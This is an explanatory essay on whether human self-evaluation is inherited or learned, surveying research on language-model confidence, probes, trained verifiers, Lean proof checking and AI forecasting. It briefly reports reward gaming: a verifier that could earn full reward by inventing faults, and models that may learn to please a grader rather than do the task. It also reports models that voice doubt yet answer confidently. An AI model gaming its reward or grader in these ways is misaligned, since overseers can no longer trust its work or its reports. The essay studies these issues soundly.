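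Chicks could provide a more direct test. Soon after hatching, they become attached to a moving object and follow it, so they need no training with food. Researchers could let the object disappear behind one of two screens, wait, and measure how long each chick searches behind the screen it chooses, as Goupil and Kouider did with infants and a hidden toy. If chicks searched longer after correct choices from the first trials, they could not have learned to do so through long practice. The ancestors of chickens and humans separated hundreds of millions of years ago, so this result would show that natural selection can build the ability, without proving that humans inherited it.

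A much larger twin study is also feasible, but it would be less decisive because it would explain only differences between people. If the observed correlations were 0.4 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins, researchers would need about 1,200 pairs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could recruit through twin registries and test people remotely, as one study of confidence did with 3,388 people.

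## How well do AI systems judge their own reasoning?

Language models, the neural networks behind AI chatbots, are a useful test of whether a system can learn to judge its answers without a part designed to do so. They produce text one small piece at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next piece before the software picks one. Webb and colleagues gave their image-recognition network a separate output for confidence, but a language model normally has no part designed to judge its answers, so the same network has to produce both the answer and any assessment of it.

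If such a model judges its answers well, general-purpose machinery and training must be enough for at least some self-evaluation. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the training may not have rewarded good judgement. Researchers can also read the activity of every unit in an open model and switch off any part of it, which neuroscientists cannot do with a human brain.

### Early results

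Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models could partly distinguish the questions they answered correctly from the ones they got wrong. In one of their methods, the model answers a question and is then asked separately whether that answer is true (described in Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*). Its confidence is the probability it gives to "true" rather than "false". Larger models tended to do better.

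A year later, Huang and colleagues found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse. The two findings are compatible, because a model can have some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones and still lower its score by revising them. For example, a model might get 80 out of 100 questions right, then revise 10 of its 20 wrong answers and only 8 of its 80 right ones. If it corrects four of the wrong answers and spoils six of the right ones, its score falls to 78.

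Results also depended on how researchers measured confidence. Steyvers and Peters report that a model's internal probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence it outputs in words. In their example, the confidence of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 78% of the time, close to Anna's 80% in the earlier example. This is moderate sensitivity, but GPT-3.5 also had a large bias because it was overconfident.

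### Reading correctness from a model's activity

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they give a final answer, and often reach several provisional answers on the way. For *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided the working of six open models into segments that each contained a provisional answer. They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from the model's internal activity at the end of each segment whether the provisional answer was correct. Morales and colleagues had used much the same method to read people's confidence from brain scans.

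The table shows how well the probes worked for one model with eight billion parameters (adjustable settings). The scores use the same measure as the GPT-3.5 score, and guessing would give 0.5.

| Probe trained on | School maths | Competition maths | Harder competition maths | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Competition maths | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
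| Logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes transferred well between school and competition maths, but the one trained on school maths was almost useless for logic puzzles. This is partly because this model's activity carried less information about correctness in logic, where even a probe trained on logic puzzles scored only 0.67. That probe still ranked maths answers fairly well, but its confidence was off by an average of 17 to 31 percentage points on the three sets of maths problems. The model's activity may therefore contain a signal that different subjects share, but the probe would need adjusting for each subject before anyone could trust its confidence scores.

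For a larger model, a probe scored above 0.9 on the harder competition problems. Zhang and colleagues also found that the activity of a model similar to the eight-billion-parameter one, but not trained to reason at length, contained much less information about whether its answers were right. Training in long reasoning may therefore strengthen the signal.

The probe could make a reasonable prediction before the model reached its provisional answer. A tenth of the way through a segment, its accuracy was already 65%, compared with a peak of 79%. The network might encode early on whether its approach will work. But the probe might instead be detecting how hard the problem is, and many brain-imaging results are difficult to interpret for the same reason.

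Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop a model's reasoning once a provisional answer looked reliable. This cut the text by up to 24% without reducing accuracy, and they concluded that the models carry information about correctness that they don't use efficiently. The conclusion is plausible, although a probe that only detected easy problems could also shorten the text by stopping early on those. A stricter test would check whether the probe can separate right from wrong provisional answers to the same problem.

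A probe can find information in a model, but it can't show that the model relies on it. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) came closer to showing this in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, with an experiment much like a lesion study. They trained a model on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Switching off as few as three attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another, could stop the model from verifying its answers. They also found similar components in a general reasoning model.

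Training can therefore produce parts that self-checking depends on, even though nobody designed them for it. But these parts may not be dedicated to checking. The heads mainly responsible were of a kind that draws information from the preceding piece of text, which is useful for many purposes, and the supposed Donkey Kong transistors show that losing a part can disrupt a single task even when the part isn't specific to that task. Checking is also unusually simple in this game, because the model only has to compare its result with the target.

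### What a model learns from rating itself

Training can greatly improve a model's confidence estimates without teaching it to recognise its mistakes in general. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten fairly small open models to predict, before answering each multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The test questions covered different topics from the training questions.

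Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. Some of this gain may come from a change in method, because the researchers asked the untrained models to state their confidence as a number but read the trained models' confidence directly from their internal activity.

Yax and colleagues then investigated what the trained confidence was based on. One possibility was consistency, meaning how strongly a model favours a single option. They defined it as

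consistency = 1 − H / ln(M)

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is higher when they are more evenly spread. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its consistency is 0.88. If its favourite option is right, its chance of answering correctly is 97%, and if its favourite is wrong, the chance is only 1%. Consistency is the same in both cases.

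On unfamiliar medical topics, one model's confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Its confidence never fell below the 25% accuracy expected from guessing, even on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions were much closer to the training questions, its confidence correlated almost perfectly with its accuracy (0.99). Most of the other models showed a similar pattern.

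On unfamiliar topics, then, these models could be unsure of an answer but could not conclude that it was probably wrong. The simplest first-order account of human confidence has the same limitation. People may use a similar shortcut. Steyvers and Peters mention a theory by the psychologist Asher Koriat in which people's confidence depends on how consistently the same answer comes to mind. But people can also notice some errors immediately, which consistency alone would not explain.

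### Do recent models match people?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models, up to GPT-5, with 36 people in *AwarenessBench*. The test covers metacognition and three other kinds of awareness, such as understanding social situations. On the questions that people also answered, the best model scored 66.8 overall, about the same as engineers (66.7) and slightly above PhD students (65.8) and high-school students (62.7). The median model scored 57.9. Most models scored well below people on metacognition.

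This gap in metacognition is hard to interpret. The score combines a questionnaire, a test of whether the model can list the facts it used to solve a problem, and a measure of how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. A model that rated every answer at 75% and was right 75% of the time would get full marks on the confidence measure, even if it couldn't recognise any of its mistakes.

Other comparisons give mixed results. According to *Metacognition in LLMs*, a review by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), models generally have weak to moderate sensitivity. Some commercial models were more sensitive than people on particular tasks, such as predicting American football results, but those experiments tended to use fewer than 50 examples. Unlike people, models also struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how well they had done. In one study, long reasoning improved models' answers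 but made their self-assessment worse.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a better result. A model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with a score of about 0.88, and the relationship remained after the researchers accounted for difficulty. The model became less confident when information was missing, but not significantly less confident when information conflicted, even though conflict is often just as good a reason for doubt.

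*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether models act on their doubts. Twenty models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered questions and then chose to keep or withdraw each answer. The main score is the percentage of wrong answers withdrawn minus the percentage of right answers withdrawn. If Anna and Ben each withdrew every answer they were unsure about, Anna would score 60 and Ben would score zero. The table gives average scores for some of the models on five tasks.

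| Model | Rank for accuracy | Rank for withdrawal score | Withdrawal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1 | 9 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 19 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 1 | 39.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 2 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18 | 17 | 5.1 |

Cacioli describes the two rankings as roughly the reverse of each other, although GPT-5.4 nano did badly on both. The most accurate models may be at a disadvantage because their few remaining mistakes could be the hardest to notice. On six trick questions, 17 of the 20 models got every question wrong, kept all their answers and bet that they were right.

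A model can score low even if it has some information about its mistakes. Five models kept almost every answer, whereas DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers although nearly all of them were right. These results could reflect a general bias towards keeping or withdrawing answers. Zhang and colleagues' results make this more plausible, because they suggest that a model can contain information about whether its answers are correct without using it.

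Model size had no consistent effect on the scores. On the task designed to measure metacognition, larger models did better in the GPT-5.4 family, worse in the Qwen family, and about the same in the Gemma family. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score ranged from 8 to 93 depending on the task. Cacioli ran the test only once per model, so some of this variation may be noise, which also affects human M-ratios.

The newest results come from a test of factual knowledge. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests encourage overconfidence by rewarding guesses, and introduce one that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has since tested models from late 2026 on an updated version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, the highest on both measures.

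The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Claude Fable 5.2 must have got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. When it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time, compared with only 4% of the time for Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon.

That low rate shows that the Gemini models were cautious, but not necessarily that they judged their answers well. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The next lowest rate, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that probably achieved it by declining often. To measure sensitivity, researchers would also need to know how many of the declined questions each model would have answered correctly.

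Neither Cacioli nor Artificial Analysis tested people, and the comparisons with people described above used older models. It is therefore unclear whether the best models of late 2026 are still worse than people at judging their own answers.

### Three ways to add a judge

Developers can train a model to criticise itself, train a separate model as a verifier, or send the model's work to an external checker that does not learn. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company DeepSeek, combined self-criticism with a trained verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a model that writes mathematical proofs. They wanted to reward sound reasoning because a model rewarded only for correct final answers can reach them through faulty steps, and because many theorems have no final answer to check.

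They trained the verifier as follows:

1. They collected 17,503 problems, mainly from competitions, and used an existing model to write proofs.
2. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.
3. The researchers trained a model to list the faults in a proof and predict its score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.
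4. The verifier could still earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score but inventing the faults. Mathematicians therefore rated a set of the verifier's reports, and the researchers used the ratings to train a "meta-verifier" that judged whether the reported faults were real.
5. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating and continued training.

The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted scores as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier also provided the reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to produce whatever the meta-verifier rates highly.

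Shao and colleagues next trained a model to write proofs, using the verifier's scores as rewards. When asked to write and assess a proof in one go, the model tended to label the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. It could improve a proof when given outside criticism. Similarly, in the experiment by Trouche and colleagues, many people rejected their own arguments once they believed someone else had written them.

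To train the model to criticise itself, the researchers changed its reward to

reward = 0.76 × P + 0.24 × A

where P is the verifier's score for the proof and A is a score for the model's assessment of its own proof. A is high when the model gives its proof the same score as the verifier does and describes real faults. If the model writes a fatally flawed proof and calls it perfect, it earns nothing. If it accurately describes the flaws, it earns up to 0.24. A complete proof that the model correctly recognises as complete earns 1. Admitting a mistake therefore pays better than hiding it, but fixing the mistake pays best.

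The trained model wrote 32 proofs for each of 31 difficult Olympiad problems, and the ones it rated highest were much better than average, according to the verifier. The average proof also improved with more rounds of self-criticism, up to seven.

For major competitions, the system kept a pool of proofs for each problem, critiqued each one 64 times and revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. These results combine a strong proof writer, trained self-criticism and a lot of computing, so they don't show how much of the success came from better judgement.

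As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues generated many critiques of each new proof and used the meta-verifier to check whether the faults they described were real. If it confirmed enough of the most severe critiques, the proof received the low score they gave it. If it confirmed no faults, the proof received full marks. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced all human scoring, but it still depended on what the verifiers had originally learned from mathematicians.

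The researchers started the proof writer from a copy of the verifier and later combined both skills in a single model, which wrote and checked the competition proofs. That model had been trained specifically to judge proofs, but it had no equivalent of a brain region dedicated to judging. In Yax and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the adjustments that taught models to rate themselves also left those versions unable to answer questions. Similar networks can therefore do both jobs or specialise in one, depending on how people train them.

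An AI system does not need to learn to judge its own reasoning well if an external checker can check that reasoning. Lean, for example, is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A person or an AI system first translates the theorem into Lean, and the AI system then writes a proof. A small core program checks that every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. It would reject any attempted proof that 47 plus 38 is 75 rather than 85. If a step fails, the AI system can use the error message to try again.

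The main advantage of checking proofs with Lean is reliability. DeepSeek's verifier could overlook the same subtle flaw in all 64 of its critiques, whereas Lean accepts an invalid step only if the checking program itself has a bug. Developers can also use Lean's verdicts as training rewards without worrying that the model will learn to write persuasive but invalid proofs. A rejection is less informative than an acceptance, because the idea behind a failed proof may be sound.

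Lean also doesn't check whether the translation matches the original question. If someone translated the bat-and-ball problem but wrote that the bat costs $1.00, instead of $1.00 more than the ball, Lean would accept a proof that the ball costs 10 cents. A model that relies on Lean is using an external check rather than judging its own reasoning, like a person who checks a sum with a calculator.

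### When nobody can check the answer

Many useful tasks, such as advising someone about a friendship or settling a dilemma, have no answer that a program or a mathematician could mark as correct. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Self-evaluation may partly explain this gap, because models get much clearer feedback about their judgement when answers can be checked.

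Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They analysed about 192,000 records of reasoning from 18 models and 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. Fifteen of the models, all open, worked on the same 30 problems as the people. Some problems had a clear answer, while others required a diagnosis or an analysis of a messy situation. GPT-4.1 marked where any of 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step or assessing one's own knowledge, appeared in each record.

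Models checked their steps and overall progress much less on less structured problems than on more structured ones, while people checked about as often on both. On a scale from zero to two, people's references to their own limits rose by 0.11 points on the less structured problems, while models' fell by 0.16. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that people monitor themselves more when they are uncertain, whereas models do so more when an answer can be checked. This would make sense if models learn to check their work mainly from training on problems with checkable answers.

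The models checked individual steps 71% less in records that led to wrong answers than in those that led to right ones, and people checked about 42% less. This doesn't prove that the lack of checking caused the mistakes, because easier problems may also be easier to check. People and models differed more clearly in coherence. People's reasoning became much less coherent when it failed, while the models' reasoning stayed almost as coherent as usual, so a reader would have fewer clues that a model had gone wrong.

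These comparisons are imperfect because people leave many steps unsaid when they think aloud, and GPT-4.1 may have recognised some elements more easily in a model's writing than in speech. The unsaid steps make it more notable that people still showed more self-awareness than the models did. The models were also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the size of the difference may have changed.

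Li, Kargupta and colleagues then gave models instructions based on the order of steps in successful reasoning. For a dilemma, for example, they told the model to identify the conflicting positions, then think of ways to resolve them, and then work out where each would lead. The five strongest models' accuracy rose by almost 10 percentage points on ill-structured problems, and by almost 19 on dilemmas, a type of ill-structured problem. The five weakest got slightly worse overall. The stronger models apparently had useful skills that they didn't apply unprompted. But GPT-4.1 graded the open-ended answers by comparing them with another model's, so part of the improvement may be that the instructions made the answers more like that model's.

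When no program can check an answer during training, a grader, such as a person or another model, has to judge it. The model being trained may then learn to please the grader rather than to do the task well.

If a theorem is stated correctly in Lean, a proof that Lean accepts is right, but a grader can misjudge advice or an essay. A model that learned to criticise its essays from a grader's scores might learn only to predict the grader's opinion, and would then miss the same flaws as the grader. Researchers could test this with essays whose flaws the grader is known to miss. If the model also missed those flaws but caught equally subtle ones that the grader usually notices, it would probably be predicting the grader's opinion rather than judging the essay.

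## How does the answer change estimates of how hard a machine judge is to build?

People who forecast AI progress sometimes use the brain as a guide, and expect a machine judge to be harder to build if humans inherit the ability to evaluate their own thoughts than if they learn it. The judge could be a separate verifier or a skill of the model that does the reasoning, as long as it reliably finds the faults in that model's work.

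### From brains to machines

If people do inherit the design, AI developers might have to find a missing component or training signal before machines could match people. But natural selection sometimes builds in abilities that an animal could have learned, because learning takes time and involves mistakes. A young monkey that needed thousands of errors to learn when to doubt itself might not survive them, whereas a model can make millions of errors in training without harm.

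Language is a partial precedent for a machine judge. Babies seem to learn language with the help of inherited social instincts, such as an interest in eye contact. Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind scientist who runs Convergent Research, pointed out in Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that language models have learned it without those instincts. But the models learned from text written by people who had the instincts, so they may have benefited indirectly. Models might learn self-evaluation in the same way.

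If people instead develop their judging circuits through practice, the right feedback might be enough to train a machine judge. This assumes that machines learn about as well as brains do, which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company SSI, doubts. In Patel's 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he argued that people learn maths and coding reliably, although both are too recent for natural selection to have prepared anyone for them. He inferred that people have a better general method of learning, not a complicated inherited head start. Humans could therefore learn self-evaluation entirely through practice, and it could still be difficult for machines to learn. The right feedback may also be hard to supply, as it is for advice and essays that no program can mark.

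If people learn from their culture how to evaluate their own thoughts, that suggests a machine needs the right examples. A language model has read far more text than any child, but writers tend to publish their conclusions and leave out the false starts. Seth Herd, who has studied how the brain makes decisions and now works on AI alignment, argues that text is very good for learning grammar, less good for learning to reason, and worst for learning to manage one's reasoning. He thinks people seldom write down their mental habits because they have practised most of them until they no longer notice them. Developers could pay people to think aloud while they work and train models on the recordings, but this would be slow and expensive.

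Examples of doubt also reflect the limits of the people who wrote them, so a model needs examples of its own mistakes to learn when its answers are likely to be wrong. If someone writes that they can't remember the capital of Burkina Faso, a model that copies the remark will express doubt about a question it could probably answer correctly. People rarely write that they are unsure how many times a letter appears in a word, because they can count, but early language models often got such questions wrong.

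### A signal that models already have

Herd accepts that humans have specific brain mechanisms for self-evaluation, with their own evolutionary origins. He mentions conflict and error signals in the anterior cingulate, and basal ganglia circuits that learn to stop actions or thoughts likely to end badly. He is still fairly optimistic about machines, because he thinks the conflict signals work much like a classifier, a small program that learns to sort examples into categories. The brain's classifier would use information other brain areas have already processed. Zhang and colleagues' probes are such classifiers, and they could often predict from a reasoning model's activity whether its answer was right.

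On this view, natural selection added something fairly simple to a brain that already contained the necessary information, and developers can do the same to a language model. Herd cites *Double-Checker*, a 2025 study of reasoning models that tended to repeat the same mistake when they reviewed their work. After modest training in criticism, and with repeated rounds of revision, they did much better on hard maths problems. Herd expects developers to narrow or close the gap with people soon, partly because better self-evaluation would reduce the computation wasted on long reasoning.

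The comparison with classifiers leaves out where the right answers come from. Zhang and colleagues could train their probes only because they had answers already marked right or wrong. Nobody marks most of a person's thoughts, so the brain's classifier must learn from something else, such as pain, surprise or other people's reactions. That feedback might be the part that natural selection supplied and the part that is hard to copy.

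A signal of doubt also helps only if the model acts on it. Kirichenko and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models were often worse than ordinary ones at declining questions that had no answer. Some expressed uncertainty in their working and then gave a confident final answer. In Nelson and Narens's terms, these models had some monitoring but poor control. Herd reads such results as evidence that models have a skill they fail to use, which is plausible. But he also says nobody knows how many of these skills people have or exactly how people learn them, so it is hard to say how much is left to copy.

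### Signals that are short to write and hard to find

Marblestone and Steven Byrnes think the inherited part lies in the brain's training signals. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone divides a learning system into its architecture, its learning rule, and the training signals that determine what it learns. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored training signals. A language model is first trained on one simple goal, predicting the next piece of text. Natural selection may have given the brain many goals, suited to different brain areas and stages of life.

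Songbirds show how an inherited signal could teach an animal to judge its own performance. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song, then practises it thousands of times. When the bird sings alone, its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note came closer to the memorised song or further from it. The bird inherits the urge to match its tutor but has to learn the tutor's song. People might similarly inherit an urge to compare their thoughts with some standard, and learn that standard from experience or from each other.

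In that case, the missing part could be very small. Patel suggested to Marblestone that a reward function may take only one line of code, so a thousand of them would fit easily into the human genome, which holds about three gigabytes. Marblestone agreed that the solution could be compact. But short instructions can be hard to discover. Someone who doesn't know a six-digit code may need a million attempts to find it, even though each attempt takes only a second to type. Testing a training signal takes much longer, because researchers have to train a model with it and then check whether the model's judgement improved.

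Marblestone would rather look for the signals in the brain. His essay cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits Byrnes's view that those regions contain most of the inherited instructions, but it doesn't show what any of the cells signal. Marblestone wants complete maps of the brain's wiring. An earlier report estimated that the first such map of a mouse brain would cost several billion dollars. He hopes new technology will cut this to tens of millions, but a human brain is about 1,000 times bigger, so mapping one would still cost billions.

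Someone could accept the whole theory and still expect ordinary training to produce a machine judge that checks proofs well. Marblestone told Patel that, as he understands Byrnes, a system needs far fewer inherited signals to be capable than to have human-like social instincts and ethics. He added that a system already trained on text might need fewer still. The signals he discusses most, such as those behind shame, laughter and friendship, have little to do with whether an argument is valid.

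Marblestone acknowledges that the theory's details are far from validated, and that it may have little relevance to AI if language models prove sufficient. Byrnes doesn't expect them to. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he says the brain runs a form of reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet, and he warns against extrapolating from language models to systems of that kind.

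Sutskever also suggests that natural selection may have hard-coded emotions that adjust people's value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. The child learned to avoid the kettle from such an estimate, and someone who gives up on an approach to a proof after a thousand steps could learn from one not to try that approach again. Sutskever describes a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage and then took hours to decide which socks to wear.

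*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* objects that the injury may have damaged the man's thinking as well as his emotions, so it may not isolate an inherited signal. Sutskever told Patel that a system can do everything without a value function that it can do with one, but more slowly. If he is right, a machine judge without an inherited signal might be slower to train but still possible to build.

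### Building judgement in deliberately

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) suspect that natural selection built metacognition into the architecture of the human brain because people need it in every situation, whereas people learn most of their strategies for particular problems. They argue by analogy that machines are unlikely to develop good metacognition from experience alone, so developers will have to build it deliberately.

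They focus mainly on skills such as recognising the limits of one's knowledge and balancing several people's interests. One of their examples is a leading cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about a patient's history. They distinguish these skills from checking one's reasoning on a problem with a clear right answer, so their argument applies less directly to a machine that checks sums or proofs.

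They object that ordinary training usually rewards a model's output but not the reasoning behind it, so a model can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. They suggest training a model to recognise which strategy a situation calls for, and then training it to carry that strategy out. Alternatively, developers could reward a model only when it gets both the strategy and the answer right.

If such training fails, the architecture may be the obstacle, just as a squirrel couldn't learn to talk however much speech it heard. A language model's later layers don't send information back to its earlier ones while it produces a piece of text. Johnson and colleagues therefore also propose adding a part that audits the model's reasoning, or checkpoints that make the model pause when its confidence falls too low.

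The evolutionary premise is the weakest part of this argument. Johnson and colleagues offer it as a starting point and accept that development and culture also matter. If people need metacognition in every situation, they also get constant practice at it, so the need could equally explain why they learn it. The worry about architecture is more serious, but a reasoning model can return to earlier steps by rereading what it has written. DeepSeek's researchers taught a model to criticise its own proofs by rewarding accurate self-criticism, without adding a special component for it. This supports the advice to train judgement directly, which could be sound even if humans inherit none of their metacognition.

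### What evolution's speed and repetition can show

Even if human self-evaluation is an inherited design, it might be easy to find. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines the argument that engineers should be able to build human-level intelligence because blind evolution produced it. The paper doesn't discuss metacognition, but much of its reasoning applies.

One problem with the argument is that everyone who considers it lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. This would be true even if intelligence arose on only one planet in a trillion, so our existence may be very weak evidence about how likely intelligence is to evolve. Some philosophers disagree, and think that our existence favours theories on which there are many observers like us. Their approach strongly implies that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, almost regardless of the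 biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will find this objectionable.

Repeated evolution is better evidence of how hard a trait is to evolve. Intelligent observers are bound to find that the traits they needed evolved at least once among their ancestors, but they aren't bound to find similar traits in distant relatives. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and the ancestors of humans and crows separated about 300 million years ago. Octopuses and crows nevertheless developed complex learning, good memories and tool use. If crows also evolved the ability to monitor their own memories, and did so independently of mammals, it probably didn't depend on a freak accident in the human line.

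Nobody knows whether crows and humans separately evolved the ability to monitor their own thoughts. Their common ancestor may already have had a simple form of it, which may have arisen only once, by luck. Crows might also monitor their memories in a way that helps them find food but could never extend to judging an argument, much as a chess program's methods don't extend to other subjects. If large brains could spread only after the dinosaurs died out, then the evolution of large brains in crows, elephants and humans depended partly on that one extinction.

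Timing provides another clue. Shulman and Bostrom consider "hard steps", each of which would take longer on average than the whole period in which a planet can support life. On the rare planets where every hard step happens in time, the steps tend to be spread across the planet's history. Suppose there were seven, with the last one completed recently and the other six scattered at random over the previous four billion years. The chance that any of those six fell within the six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated would be about

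6 × (6 million / 4 billion) = 0.9%

At most one hard step is therefore likely to separate human self-evaluation from whatever our common ancestor with chimpanzees had.

A machine judge could still be very hard to build. A single hard step could stop engineers, and a step that was easy by this standard might have taken hundreds of thousands of generations. Copying evolution's method would also be impractical. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶.

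But developers can reward a model directly for judging its answers well, whereas natural selection favoured good judgement only when it helped animals survive and reproduce.

### How far should a forecast move?

A simple calculation shows how much evidence about brains could matter. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether developers will build, within five years, a machine judge that finds faults in arguments as well as a careful expert does. She thinks success is 30% likely if people need an inherited design to evaluate their thoughts, and 70% likely if they don't. If B is her degree of belief that they do, her forecast is

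B × 30% + (1 − B) × 70%

When B is 30%, her forecast is 58%. If a new study of infants persuades her to raise B to 60%, her forecast falls to 46%. Raising B that much requires a result that is 3.5 times as likely if the design is inherited as if it is not.

Now suppose that, before she hears about the infants, she learns that language models have become much better at judging their own arguments through ordinary training. Machines apparently don't need a copy of whatever people inherit, or at least not a full one, so she raises the 30% to 55%. The infant study then has much less effect.

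| | Before the machine results | After the machine results |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if people need an inherited design | 30% | 55% |
| Chance of success if they don't | 70% | 70% |
| Forecast when B is 30% | 58% | 65.5% |
| Forecast when B is 60% | 46% | 61% |
| Effect of the infant study | −12 points | −4.5 points |

These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern is general. The effect of the infant study is the change in B multiplied by the gap between the two chances of success, which was 40 points before the machine results and 15 points after. Results from machines can narrow this gap because they are direct evidence of whether machines can do the job, whereas evidence from brains also depends on how similar brains and machines are.

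The effect could be the same if every attempt to train a good machine judge failed for years. The forecaster might then lower the 70% to 40% and keep the other figure at 30%. The infant study would lower her forecast by only three points, because she would already be pessimistic.

However, she should not give every machine result the same weight. A model that checks proofs well has learned from answers that a program or a mathematician could mark. Its success is weaker evidence that a model could learn to judge advice about a friendship, which is harder to mark. If her forecast is about a judge that can do both, success with proofs should raise the 30% by less than it would for a judge of proofs alone, and the brain evidence should keep more of its weight.

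### Where evidence from brains still counts

Brain research can probably help most with open-ended judgement. People learn to judge plans and advice although nobody marks most of their attempts. Sutskever gives the example of teenagers learning to drive, who can sense immediately how badly they are driving and are ready to drive after about ten hours of practice. If researchers discovered what produces that sense, developers might train models with a similar signal on questions that have no checkable answer. Even evidence that people inherit the sense would be useful, because it would give researchers a reason to look for a specific mechanism.

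Brain research could also suggest how to design a better judge, even if it doesn't settle where the human one came from. For example, Fleming and Daw's point that a judge shouldn't make the same mistakes as whoever it judges should apply to machines too. A verifier that starts as a copy of the model it checks may miss the same errors, although DeepSeek's results show that closely related models can still check each other usefully.

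The brain would become a better guide if developers moved towards more brain-like systems. Marblestone told Patel that researchers can look inside existing language models, but not inside a brain-like system that nobody has built. He thinks the main reason to study the brain's inherited signals is to learn how to give such a system human-like concern for others, which is a different problem from making it good at finding mistakes.

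Time may be the biggest constraint. Marblestone said that brain mapping would have little practical effect if AI transforms the world within a few years. He guessed that it would take closer to ten years, and thought that even on that timeline, useful maps would need a concerted push costing billions of dollars. Training a machine judge and testing it on arguments with known faults would be a much quicker way to find out whether one is possible in the next year or two.
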